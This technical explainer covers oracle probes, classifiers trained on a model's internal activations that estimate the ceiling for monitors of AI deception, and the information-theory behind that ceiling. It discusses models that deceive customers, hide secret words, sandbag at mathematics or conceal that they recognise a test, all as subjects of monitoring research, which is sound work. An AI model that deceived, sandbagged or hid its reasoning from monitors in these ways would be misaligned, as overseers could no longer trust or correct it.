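# Oracle Probes: Using a Model's True Internal State to Measure How Much Better a Monitor Could Be

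## What an oracle probe is and what it is compared with

An oracle probe is a small predictor that evaluators fit on an AI model's internal state to estimate how good a monitor of that model could become. The monitor that people will run has no access to that state. Machine-learning researchers loosely call any reference method an "oracle" if it has information a real system would lack, as this probe does, and the probe is used only for evaluation.

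Suppose an outside auditor is checking whether a company's chatbot deceives customers. The company provides transcripts of what the customers and the chatbot wrote, and the auditor uses them to build a monitor that gives every reply a suspicion score. The monitor ranks a deceptive reply above an honest one 78% of the time (the figures here are invented). The auditor can't tell from this figure alone whether the monitor is poor or close to the best anyone could build. But the company runs the chatbot, so it can also record the numbers the chatbot computes while processing each conversation. Its engineers train a small classifier on those numbers, using the same replies and labels, and it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. The model's internal state therefore contains information that separates deceptive from honest replies in a way the auditor's monitor misses.

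The engineers' classifier is the oracle probe. Its score estimates the ceiling, meaning the best score attainable from a stated set of information, and the 13 points between the ceiling and the auditor's monitor are the headroom. (Some papers use "headroom" for the distance from the ceiling down to the floor, the score that simple inputs such as reply length already give.)

### Internal state, probes and monitors

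A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token. These vectors, called activations, together make up the model's internal state. Researchers usually read them from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes in and adds to. In one experiment in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), the model has 40 layers and each activation vector has 2,048 entries, so there are about 80,000 numbers for each token.

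A transcript doesn't include the model's activations, and some of the information in them never reaches the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) starts from this observation and uses a model that researchers fine-tuned to keep a word secret as its test case. A second model that receives the first one's activations can sometimes name the word.

A probe is a small predictor trained to infer a label from a model's activations. The usual probe is linear and computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector, *w* holds one weight per entry of *h*, *b* is an offset, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. The formula takes one vector, but a conversation has a vector for each token, so these have to be reduced to one. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* lists the common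 choices, averaging over the tokens or taking only the last one, and proposes letting the probe learn how much weight to give each token.

A monitor is any procedure that scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal state for some property of concern. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of monitor to flag conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm. One was a probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The other was a text-only monitor, a language model that reads the conversation but no activations. A deployable monitor uses only the inputs, labels and computation available where it will run, so the auditor's monitor is limited to text, while the company's can also use activations.

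### Labels and scores

Like any other probe, an oracle probe is trained on labels that may be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10. They discarded middle scores and low-confidence ratings, and checked samples by hand. Other labels come from the way researchers set up the experiment, and a probe trained on them, including an oracle probe, may detect features of the setup instead of the intended behavior. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separate honest from deceptive cases with scores above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. Such early success suggested that the probes might be detecting the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) rather than deception, so the paper excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

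Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The auditor's 78% above was an AUROC of 0.78.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so computing it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold. But it averages over thresholds that no operator would use, because a monitor that watches millions of conversations can tolerate very few false alarms. Another common measure is therefore recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the probes looked comparable to mid-sized language models on AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best text-only monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective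 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead compute the area under the curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Balanced accuracy, which requires a threshold, is the average of the share of positives that the monitor flags and the share of negatives that it lets through. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, a monitor that never flags anything has 99% ordinary accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

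Some labels are numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) uses a linear readout of a model's hidden layers to recover the size of a written number, with a relative error of about 2.3% on simple synthetic text and 19% on scientific papers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains a probe to predict how much text a model has left to write. In one comparison, the probe's error is 34.5, against 50.5 for a regression on surface features of the text. Whether 34.5 is small depends on how much the true lengths vary, and R-squared adjusts for this variation. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to the summed squared errors of always guessing the average. An R-squared of 0 means the probe is no better than guessing the average, 1 means its predictions are perfect, and on fresh data the value can be negative.

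### Four advantages an oracle can have

Evaluators give the reference probe several advantages over the deployed monitor, and papers don't always distinguish them. In the core case, the advantage is access to the true internal state at the moment of prediction, meaning the monitored model's own activations on the text in question. An auditor could run the transcripts through some other open model and read its activations, but those would not be the monitored model's internal state.

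*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses an oracle probe to predict early on whether an AI agent, a model working through a job in many steps, will fail. Monitors normally work from what an observer can see of the run. For one set of runs, the experimenters had the model's weights and the exact tokens, so they could replay each run, stop it after the first, third, fifth or tenth turn, and read the last token's activation at four depths in the model. They fit a linear probe on these activations and compared it with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. They kept all runs of a given task on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe could not score well just by recognising a task.

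Labels from the test population can improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on real ones. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the real data raised its score, and with enough of them it outperformed the strongest text-only monitor they had prompted. The probe read the same kind of activations before and after, so the gain came from the labels. Lie detection may suffer from the same mismatch between training and test data. Anthropic describes a hypothesis that lie detectors generalise badly because researchers train them on lies unlike the ones a model produces of its own accord. However, *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that a probe trained on the target's own data can do worse than one trained elsewhere, when the target's training split gives an unreliable estimate of the direction that separates the classes.

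A reference probe may also simply be newer. Developers keep changing their models, and a probe can go stale if nobody refits it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes, updated the models, and then trained fresh probes on the updated activations. The fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale once an update lowers its AUROC by 5 points or more. Refitting does not always help, though. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from base models kept about the same accuracy on two kinds of successor, in four model families.

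The remaining advantage is hindsight in choosing a layer or a threshold. An evaluator who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best has used the test labels, even if the probe wasn't trained on them. Several papers use "oracle" to mean this kind of hindsight. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, detect false answers with a probe on the "oracle layer", the one that turned out best, and get an average AUROC of 0.952 over three models and three datasets. Always taking the middle layer gives 0.941. Averaging probes from five layers, which they chose by cross-validation within the training data, gives 0.954, so in their setting hindsight about the layer gave no advantage over careful selection. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) is stricter and picks the layer using other domains, with no labels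 from the target domain.

Hindsight about the threshold can matter more, because an oracle that tunes its threshold on the test labels avoids two problems an operator can face. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets alarm thresholds from a separate sample of harmless cases, as an operator would have to. On AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate under 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on the test data. In another setting, only 23 harmless cases were available, too few to support any threshold, so the procedure did not set one.

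If an oracle probe has all four advantages and the monitor has none, the gap between them reflects the combined effect of all four. To isolate the value of access to the internal state, the evaluator has to give both the same labels, model version, and rules for choosing layers and thresholds.

### The same probe in production

An oracle probe can be practical to run. The company in the example already computes the activations every time its chatbot answers, so it could run the engineers' classifier on live traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured the delay from capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model and found no detectable delay for a single input and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. In the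 live system described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's model family, the model processes the input once, the probe scores the activations, and a score above the threshold triggers a safeguard.

The company can deploy the classifier as a monitor, so it is an oracle only in the comparison with the auditor. "Oracle" names a role that things other than probes can fill. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compares its activation monitor with a larger language model that reads text, and calls the larger model a "strong information-set comparator". *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's decisions from records of their past behaviour, uses no activations. Its oracles are structured signals that the ordinary inputs leave out, and they are used to estimate headroom but are "not proposed as deployable methods".

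Papers use "oracle" in different ways, so readers should check what it means in each one. The "hidden-state oracle" of *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) freezes a model's parameters and optimises the hidden states themselves, rather than reading anything out of them. In *THEIA* (2026), the "oracle reference" is an accuracy of 73.4% against which the paper compares its probes, so the probes are being evaluated and are not the oracle. An oracle probe's accuracy is also not necessarily an upper bound. The ideal user of a given set of information has the highest possible accuracy by definition, as *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) notes in a proof, but a fitted probe only estimates that ideal. *AquaMend* (2026), which is about robots that recover from mistaken beliefs, makes a similar distinction.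 Its oracle follows a fixed rule, and the paper calls it only "clairvoyant" unless further conditions hold.

Neuroscientists were already using a similar limit, called the noise ceiling, to test models that predict how a brain region responds to pictures. The region's response varies when the same picture is shown several times, and a model given only the picture cannot predict that variation. Researchers therefore use the agreement between repeated responses to set the ceiling, and often report a model's score as a share of it. An oracle probe instead estimates a limit by training a predictor on richer information, and the training may not find the best predictor.

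### Activation oracles

Readers are most likely to confuse oracle probes with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record activation vectors from the original, write the copy a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, and add the recorded vectors to the copy's own activations at the placeholders. The question can be about anything, such as whether the sentiment is positive or what the secret word is. They trained the copy on about a million examples, then tested it on models with secrets. In the secret-word game, the activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

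An oracle probe returns a score for the single question its labels define. An activation oracle can answer new questions without retraining, but Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a companion post, lists several drawbacks. Each answer takes several runs of a full language model. The answer may also reflect the oracle's own inferences. For example, if the studied model has represented several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, the oracle might make that inference itself. At worst, it makes up a plausible answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes information that a linear probe can decode but the activation oracle fails to report.

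Investigators mostly use activation oracles to find out what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, gives an automated auditor an activation oracle that returns five free-text descriptions for each token position. That auditor is in a far better position than one that has only transcripts. An activation oracle can also be used in place of a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks one whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", restricts the answer to those two words, and takes the difference between their scores. This gives one number per case, which an evaluator could use as a ceiling estimate like any other.

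It is unclear whether an activation oracle would set a higher ceiling than a probe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that activation oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes quite consistently and never significantly beat them. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, an activation oracle scored 0.80 and a probe 0.63 on one hard case, a model with a hidden goal of underperforming at mathematics. The oracle read all 64 layers at every position, while the probe read six layers over the last exchange, and the paper says the comparison is not like for like.

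## When the oracle's score is a real upper bound

In the auditor's example, the company's probe scored 0.91 and the auditor's monitor scored 0.78. If four premises hold, no monitor the auditor builds can score above 0.91, but each premise can fail.

Write *Y* for the label, here whether a reply is deceptive. Write *M* for everything the monitor receives, and *H* for the internal state that the engineers recorded, which is usually a small part of the whole, such as one layer's vector at the last token. The premises are:

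1. The probe and the monitor face the same cases, with the same labels and the same metric.
2. Anything in *M* that bears on *Y* is also in *H*. In the language of probability, *Y* is independent of *M* given *H*, so someone who knows the recorded state learns nothing more about the label from the monitor's input.
3. The fitted probe comes close to the best prediction that *H* allows.
4. The probe's measured score is not inflated, as it would be if the engineers had tried many layers on the test data and reported the best.

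The oracle and the monitor need to be scored on the same cases because the ceiling depends on the data as well as the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies from study to study. Garg knew the rules of the simulation, so could calculate the best R-squared that any predictor could reach for one of the quantities involved. It was 0.82 on data like the training data but only 0.47 on data dominated by sampling noise, although the inputs and the target were of the same kind.

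The choice of label matters as much, because a probe trained on one label might not set an upper bound for a closely related one. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on the activations of models solving hard mathematics problems. They compared failed attempts that one step had ruined partway through with failed attempts in which a correct answer had remained possible to the end. In the larger of their two models, a probe trained on whether the final answer was right scored a ruined attempt as more likely to succeed than one of the other kind with probability 0.76. For a probe trained on how often fresh continuations succeeded, that probability was 0.40. Both probes took the same activations as input, though their training also differed in other ways.

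### Deriving the bound

For any metric that depends only on the predictions and the labels, such as accuracy, AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, let A(*Z*) be the best score that any rule with input *Z* could reach over the whole population of cases. The rule may be as complicated as necessary and may use random numbers.

Someone who has *M* and also receives *H* can ignore *H* and keep their old rule, so A(*M*, *H*) is at least A(*M*). The best attainable score therefore can't fall as information grows. Garg gives the corresponding proof for R-squared. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the target's average value given the available information, and the variance left around that average can't increase with more information.

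The independence premise then makes *M* redundant, because someone who has only *H* can imitate any monitor. They draw an artificial monitor input at random from the inputs that occur together with that state, and apply the monitor's rule to it. Given the state, the label has no connection with the monitor's input, so the artificial inputs go with each label exactly as often as the real ones do, and the imitation earns the monitor's score. The same trick imitates any rule that uses *M* and *H* together, so A(*M*, *H*) = A(*H*). In order, the steps are:

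monitor's score ≤ A(*M*) ≤ A(*M*, *H*) = A(*H*) ≈ probe's measured score

The equality at the end is approximate because both fitting the probe and measuring its score can introduce error. Over the whole population, a fitted probe can score at most A(*H*). If it scores far lower, the probe and the monitor are both below A(*H*), and we can no longer tell from the argument which is higher. Inflation raises the measured score, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

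Independence is seldom exact, and even a small violation can matter. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves a bound for monitors that use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Adding the chain of thought to the prompt raises the best attainable accuracy by at least 0 and at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the conditional mutual information, or how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, when the prompt is already known. The same inequality holds with the recorded state in place of the prompt and the monitor's input in place of the chain of thought. Finding that the monitor's input is almost redundant is therefore weak reassurance, because even if it carries only 0.005 nats about the label beyond what the state carries (a fair coin flip carries about 0.69), the inequality allows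 the best monitor to beat A(*H*) by up to 10 percentage points.

Suppose deceptive and honest replies are equally common, and the model's state is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time. The monitor's input is a bit that matches the state's bit 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the label. The monitor's bit agrees with the label when both links are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), for a total of 0.74. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.90 from the state and 0.74 from the monitor's input, and no monitor using that input can close the 16-point gap. Using both bits together would still give 0.90.

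Suppose the auditor also has customer complaints that match the label 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's state. A monitor that relies on them has an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a flawless probe. The monitor can do better because the complaints describe what happened after the conversation, which activations recorded during it could not reflect.

### The text already contains the information

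In the example with noisy bits, the monitor's input is a degraded copy of the state. For a language model, the state usually depends on the monitor's input instead. A given model computes its activations deterministically from the text, so anyone who has the complete text *X* and a copy of the model can compute *H*. Therefore, A(*X*) must be at least A(*H*).

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If *H* is a function of *X*, the mutual information between *H* and the label *Y* can't exceed the mutual information between *X* and *Y*. Subhnil and colleagues write that a probe on hidden states "is no stronger than" a probe on the text that produced them. This is the main objection to calling an oracle probe's score an upper bound, because a text-only monitor with the whole transcript starts with at least as much information as the oracle. Garg therefore defines the ceiling by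 the model's full input and measures the activation probe against it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the state almost never contains less information than the text, even though a model has to fit thousands of tokens into a vector of a few thousand numbers. They study decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. For any two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the two last-token vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values that has no volume. They then construct parameter values that give the two prompts different vectors, which shows that the function is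 not zero everywhere. A randomly initialised model therefore gives two different prompts the same vector with probability 0, and they show that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

They also ran billions of comparisons between prompts on six language models and found no collisions. The theorem has exceptions. For example, collisions can occur if someone rounds the numbers to low precision or gives two tokens identical embeddings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from activations to a model's output probabilities.

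If the text determines the state and the state identifies the text, A(*H*) and A(*X*) are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already reached this conclusion in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, where they asked how much grammar BERT, an early language model, encodes. They assumed that no two sentences share an embedding. On that assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does, and so do the vectors of any other model, good or bad, that keeps different sentences apart. A perfect probe would therefore teach researchers nothing about the model, only about language. They also show that a fitted probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation, so they advise using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

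So if the transcripts contain everything the model processed, missing information can't explain the auditor's 13-point gap. The bound also reverses direction, because A(*X*) ≥ A(*H*) ≥ the probe's true score. A measured 0.91, if it is not inflated, then shows that at least 0.91 is attainable from the text, but not how much more is attainable.

### Where the state does add information

The objection assumes that the monitor has all the text the model processed and that the auditor knows which model processed it, but neither is guaranteed.

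A company may withhold the system prompt or the model's reasoning and release only what the customer saw. The activations depend on the withheld text, so they can be used to answer questions that the released transcript leaves open. For instance, two visible conversations can be identical but have different labels because only one chatbot had a hidden instruction to push a product regardless of the customer's needs.

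The auditor may also not know which model produced a transcript. For example, some transcripts might come from an ordinary chatbot and others from a copy fine-tuned to deceive. The same text produces different activations in models with different weights, so the auditor can't determine the state from the text alone. The model described earlier that keeps a secret word is another example, because fine-tuning put the word into its weights.

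Timing also matters. If the monitor has to give its verdict after the third turn and the oracle uses activations from the tenth, the oracle benefits from text the monitor could not have seen. Subhnil and colleagues prove a formal version of this limit. They define the point at which an attempt at a problem becomes hopeless by the highest chance of success at the current step or any later one. If that highest chance can still vary given the text so far, no function of that text can return it exactly, whatever labels or training method an evaluator uses. This limit does not apply to a probe that reads the completed attempt.

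In all these cases, part of the gap can come from information the monitor doesn't have, and no improvement in how it reads the text would close that part.

### Usable information

When the monitor has the complete text, the usual explanation for the probe's advantage is that the model has already done some of the reasoning the monitor would need to do. To decide whether a reply is deceptive, for example, a monitor may have to recognize that a statement conflicts with a much earlier document. If the model has already compared the two while writing the reply, a simple readout of its internal state can pick up the result.

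Mutual information doesn't capture this benefit because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to everyone else until someone decrypts them.

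Their remedy is to say in advance what the observer can do. Let *V* be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor *f* in the family takes an input *x* and returns a probability for each possible label. The uncertainty that remains after seeing *X* is the smallest average of −log *f*(*y* | *x*) that any member of the family achieves. The usable information, which they call *V*-information, is the difference that the input makes:

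usable information from *X* = (uncertainty with no input) − (uncertainty with *X*)

Xu and colleagues require the family *V* to contain a predictor that ignores the input, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. Under a narrower family, computation can create usable information. Decryption, for example, raises it from almost nothing to the amount in the plain text. With linear predictors and a Gaussian error of fixed size, usable information is R-squared multiplied by the variance of the label, so the R-squared of a linear readout is a rescaled measure of usable information.

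Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information approaches the true value at a known rate as the sample grows, with a tighter guarantee for simpler families. But the estimate holds for only one kind of observer and one kind of data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" and points out that estimating it assumes the fitting and held-out data come from the same distribution.

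Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this framework in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the data-processing argument and conclude that measuring mutual information was not the purpose of probing. A representation is useful because it makes a property easier to extract, and the choice of *V* is a hypothesis about how the model stores that property.

Processing can raise a classifier's score even though the data processing inequality says it can't raise mutual information, as an experiment by Subhnil and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to distinguish problems beyond a model's ability from problems it could have solved if not for one bad step. The classifier did better with transcoder activations than with the hidden states at the same layers. A transcoder is a fixed approximation of part of the network that represents its computation as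 a much longer vector of mostly zeros. Since this vector comes from the same model processing the same text, it can't contain more information about the label than the text does. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the extra width explains part of the improvement, but they did not test a random encoding of equal width.

Their comparison with text is more ambiguous. A probe that predicts whether the final answer is right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 margin they set in advance. Eleven features are also a crude summary of a long text, so a better text monitor might close the gap without using activations.

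### How a monitor can beat the oracle

An oracle probe still measures something worthwhile if we define information as usable information. But its score then depends on what the probe can compute, so a monitor with other abilities can exceed it.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the cleanest example. Let the state consist of two independent fair bits, *a* and *b*, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The state determines the label, so the attainable accuracy is 1. But neither bit is correlated with the label. Logistic regression adds separate contributions from the two bits, so its best fit gives both zero weight and assigns every case a probability of 0.5, which puts its AUROC at chance.

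Other linear rules do a little better. Flagging every case in which *a* or *b* is 1 gives the right answer for three of the four combinations, or 75%. No linear rule can exceed this, because no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. A monitor that receives a noisy copy of the label, right 80% of the time, is therefore more accurate than any linear probe. The independence premise still holds, because everything relevant in the monitor's input is also in the state.

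Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers had used probes to argue that its activations represent the board. Garg compared the probes with a predictor that uses only which player placed each disc and ignores later flips. This predictor is right about 80% of the time. When probes on the activations classify squares as black, white or empty, a linear probe is right only 74% of the time, less often than the predictor, while a nonlinear probe is right 89% of the time. If the discs are instead labelled "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reaches 99%. The XOR structure would explain this, because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black, and neither fact alone determines it.

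The independence premise can also fail when the transcript is the monitor's only source, because engineers rarely record the model's whole state. Suppose a reply is deceptive when it promises a refund and the company policy at the start of the conversation forbids refunds. Half of the conversations contain a promise, and half have a policy that forbids refunds, independently of each other. The engineers record one layer at the last token. A probe can detect from that vector whether the reply promised a refund, but it can't recover the policy, which appeared thousands of tokens earlier. All deceptive replies contain a promise, and so do a third of the honest ones, so the probe's AUROC is 0.83, with ties counted as half. A text-only monitor that finds the policy in the transcript and recognises promises correctly 90% of the time can reach an AUROC of 0.97.

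Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the policy almost surely leaves some trace in the last vector. But a trace that distinguishes two prompts in principle may be too faint or tangled for a probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples. Their method for reconstructing a prompt, SipIt, works through the text from the start, trying candidate tokens at each position and keeping the one that reproduces the recorded activation. It needs one layer's activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient reconstruction from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise distinguishes the existence of a single correct answer from the difficulty of computing it efficiently.

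Sometimes the recorded state lacks information that is available in the text. Subhnil and colleagues found that, for about half of the attempts in their data, the vector stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so these vectors could not reflect how the attempt ended, whereas the eleven text features, which include the position of the final answer, could capture this.

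### A richer probe and a combined oracle

The XOR case needs a more flexible probe. Adding the product *ab* as a third input is enough, because the label equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, so logistic regression can then separate the classes perfectly. With real activations, nobody knows which products to add, so evaluators use neural networks or boosted decision trees as probes. In Garg's simulated studies, where the exact ceiling is known, it was 0.82. A linear readout of features of the full input gave an estimate of 0.63, whereas a set of readouts that included nonlinear ones came close to the exact value.

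More flexible probes need more data, though. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. In theory, BERT's vectors must be at least as informative about parts of speech as those from fastText, a method that assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. In Turkish, however, the probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for the probe on fastText's. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They attributed the theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited training data.

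The refund case needs a combined oracle, which is an oracle probe fitted on both the internal state and everything the deployable monitor sees. The independence premise is then unnecessary, because the pair (*M*, *H*) contains everything in *M*. The chain shortens to monitor's score ≤ A(*M*) ≤ A(*M*, *H*). The combined oracle can use the promise from the activations and the policy from the transcript, so its AUROC can reach 1.

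The design comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who fit one probe on a baseline representation and another on the baseline concatenated with the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. They worried that a representation encoding only what the baseline leaves out could score below the baseline when probed separately and look useless, even though the two together would predict the label better than either alone.

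Their results show that the change can alter a conclusion. ELMo is an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. In separate comparisons, the first layer appears to add 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second 0.16. With joint probes, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers came from information that the word vectors already supplied.

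An oracle that combines several inputs still needs a probe that fits them well. For Othello-GPT's black and white labels, Garg joined the activations to the summary of disc placements and fitted a linear probe on both. Its accuracy was 0.767, against 0.768 for a linear probe on the placements alone, so combining the inputs did not overcome the limits of a linear readout. In the simulated studies, a linear probe on the activations had an R-squared of 0.60, and adding the extra inputs lowered it to 0.59. Over the whole population, extra inputs can't make the best possible probe worse, but a probe fitted to a finite sample can also fit the noise in each added input.

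When the monitor is a large language model, giving a small probe the monitor's full input alongside the activations is impractical, so an evaluator can give the combined oracle the monitor's score instead. Even a linear probe can then match the monitor by copying that score and giving the activations zero weight, although training on limited data may not find a rule that good. Subhnil and colleagues did the reverse, adding their probe's score to the eleven text features. The AUROC rose by a small but statistically significant amount, so the activations contained information that their text classifier had not extracted.

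This arrangement sets an upper bound for the monitor whose score the oracle includes, and for other monitors that make no better use of the same input. A stronger future language model reading the same transcript could score higher than the oracle, because it could do computation that neither the present monitor nor the probe can do. If the transcript is complete, the data-processing inequality does not rule this out.

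## Choosing the label and the state, and fitting the probe

To fit an oracle probe, an evaluator has to choose a label, record the model's state, split the cases into training and test data, and select one of many candidate probes. The label determines which prediction task the ceiling applies to. Mistakes in the later steps mostly make the ceiling too low or too high, and a precaution against one of these errors often doesn't prevent the other.

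### Choosing a label

The evaluator needs to know whether each label is true without relying on the probe. One way is to construct the cases, for example by instructing the chatbot to lie in half of the conversations. The evaluator then knows every label in advance, but the probe may detect the setup rather than the lying.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* contains an extreme case of a label that can be predicted from the prompt's wording. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that someone is testing it, and to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. Each prompt's label is whether the sign appears. In one benchmark, BBH, every prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could match that score without detecting whether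 the model suspects a test.

They also checked what the sign meant by comparing it with the original model's remarks across 3,176 prompts. The sign tended to appear where the model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where it had remarked on the intent behind a request (−0.09). A ceiling estimated with this label therefore applies only to recognising test questions, which is one part of evaluation awareness.

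The way an example is constructed can also make its label false. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used a language model to disguise requests for help with cyberattacks as stories. The rewriting could have made a malicious request harmless, so an automated rater checked that the answer to each story was still harmful.

Alternatively, the evaluator can label each case by its outcome, such as whether an agent fails at its task. This avoids having to judge the model's intentions, but the outcome depends partly on luck, because language models usually choose their words by random sampling. Suppose half of an agent's situations lead to failure 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A probe that identified the kind of situation perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.80, because the outcome also depends on random choices made after the state was recorded. Running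 each case several times shows how large this effect is. In the section-sign study, repeated runs rarely changed the label, so the researchers used one run per prompt.

Outcomes can also be missing, because if a safeguard stops a conversation, nobody learns how it would have ended. The section-sign researchers had a similar problem with activations from inside the answer. They could use only answers in which the sign had not appeared yet, so positive cases became scarce at later positions, and they call those scores tentative.

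The remaining option is annotation, in which people or a language model read each transcript and judge it. If the annotators mislabel a random fraction *e* of the cases, and the two classes are equally common, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the engineers' 0.91 would come out as 0.83 and the auditor's 0.78 as 0.72. The gap would shrink from 13 points to about 10, so random errors make the headroom look smaller. Systematic errors are harder to allow for. If a language model labels the transcripts, a monitor built on the same model may repeat its mistakes and be scored as correct, while the oracle is scored as wrong on cases it has right. To estimate the error rate, the evaluator can ask people to relabel a random sample without showing them the original labels or the probe's scores.

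### Declaring the information, the actions and the metric

Before fitting anything, the evaluator should write down what information the oracle may use, what actions it may take, and what metric will measure its performance. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) argues that a headroom figure applies to one combination of these three and is weak evidence about any other. In the paper's notation, *J*\*(*I*, *A*) is the best value of the metric *J* that any policy can reach with the information *I* and the actions *A*. Adding information or actions can never lower this value.

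His example is an agent that invests in a simulated market. The market switches between boom, stagnation and crisis, and the agent has to infer which state it is in. Alzahrani gave an oracle the true state and compared it with the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. When the oracle could only switch between those two portfolios, it gained 0.07 ± 0.08, which is compatible with no gain. When it could hold a different set of assets in each market state, it gained 0.28 ± 0.08. The oracle had the same information both times, so anyone who had run only the restricted test would have wrongly concluded that knowing the market state helped little. The same reasoning applies to agents that contain a language model, although this one doesn't.

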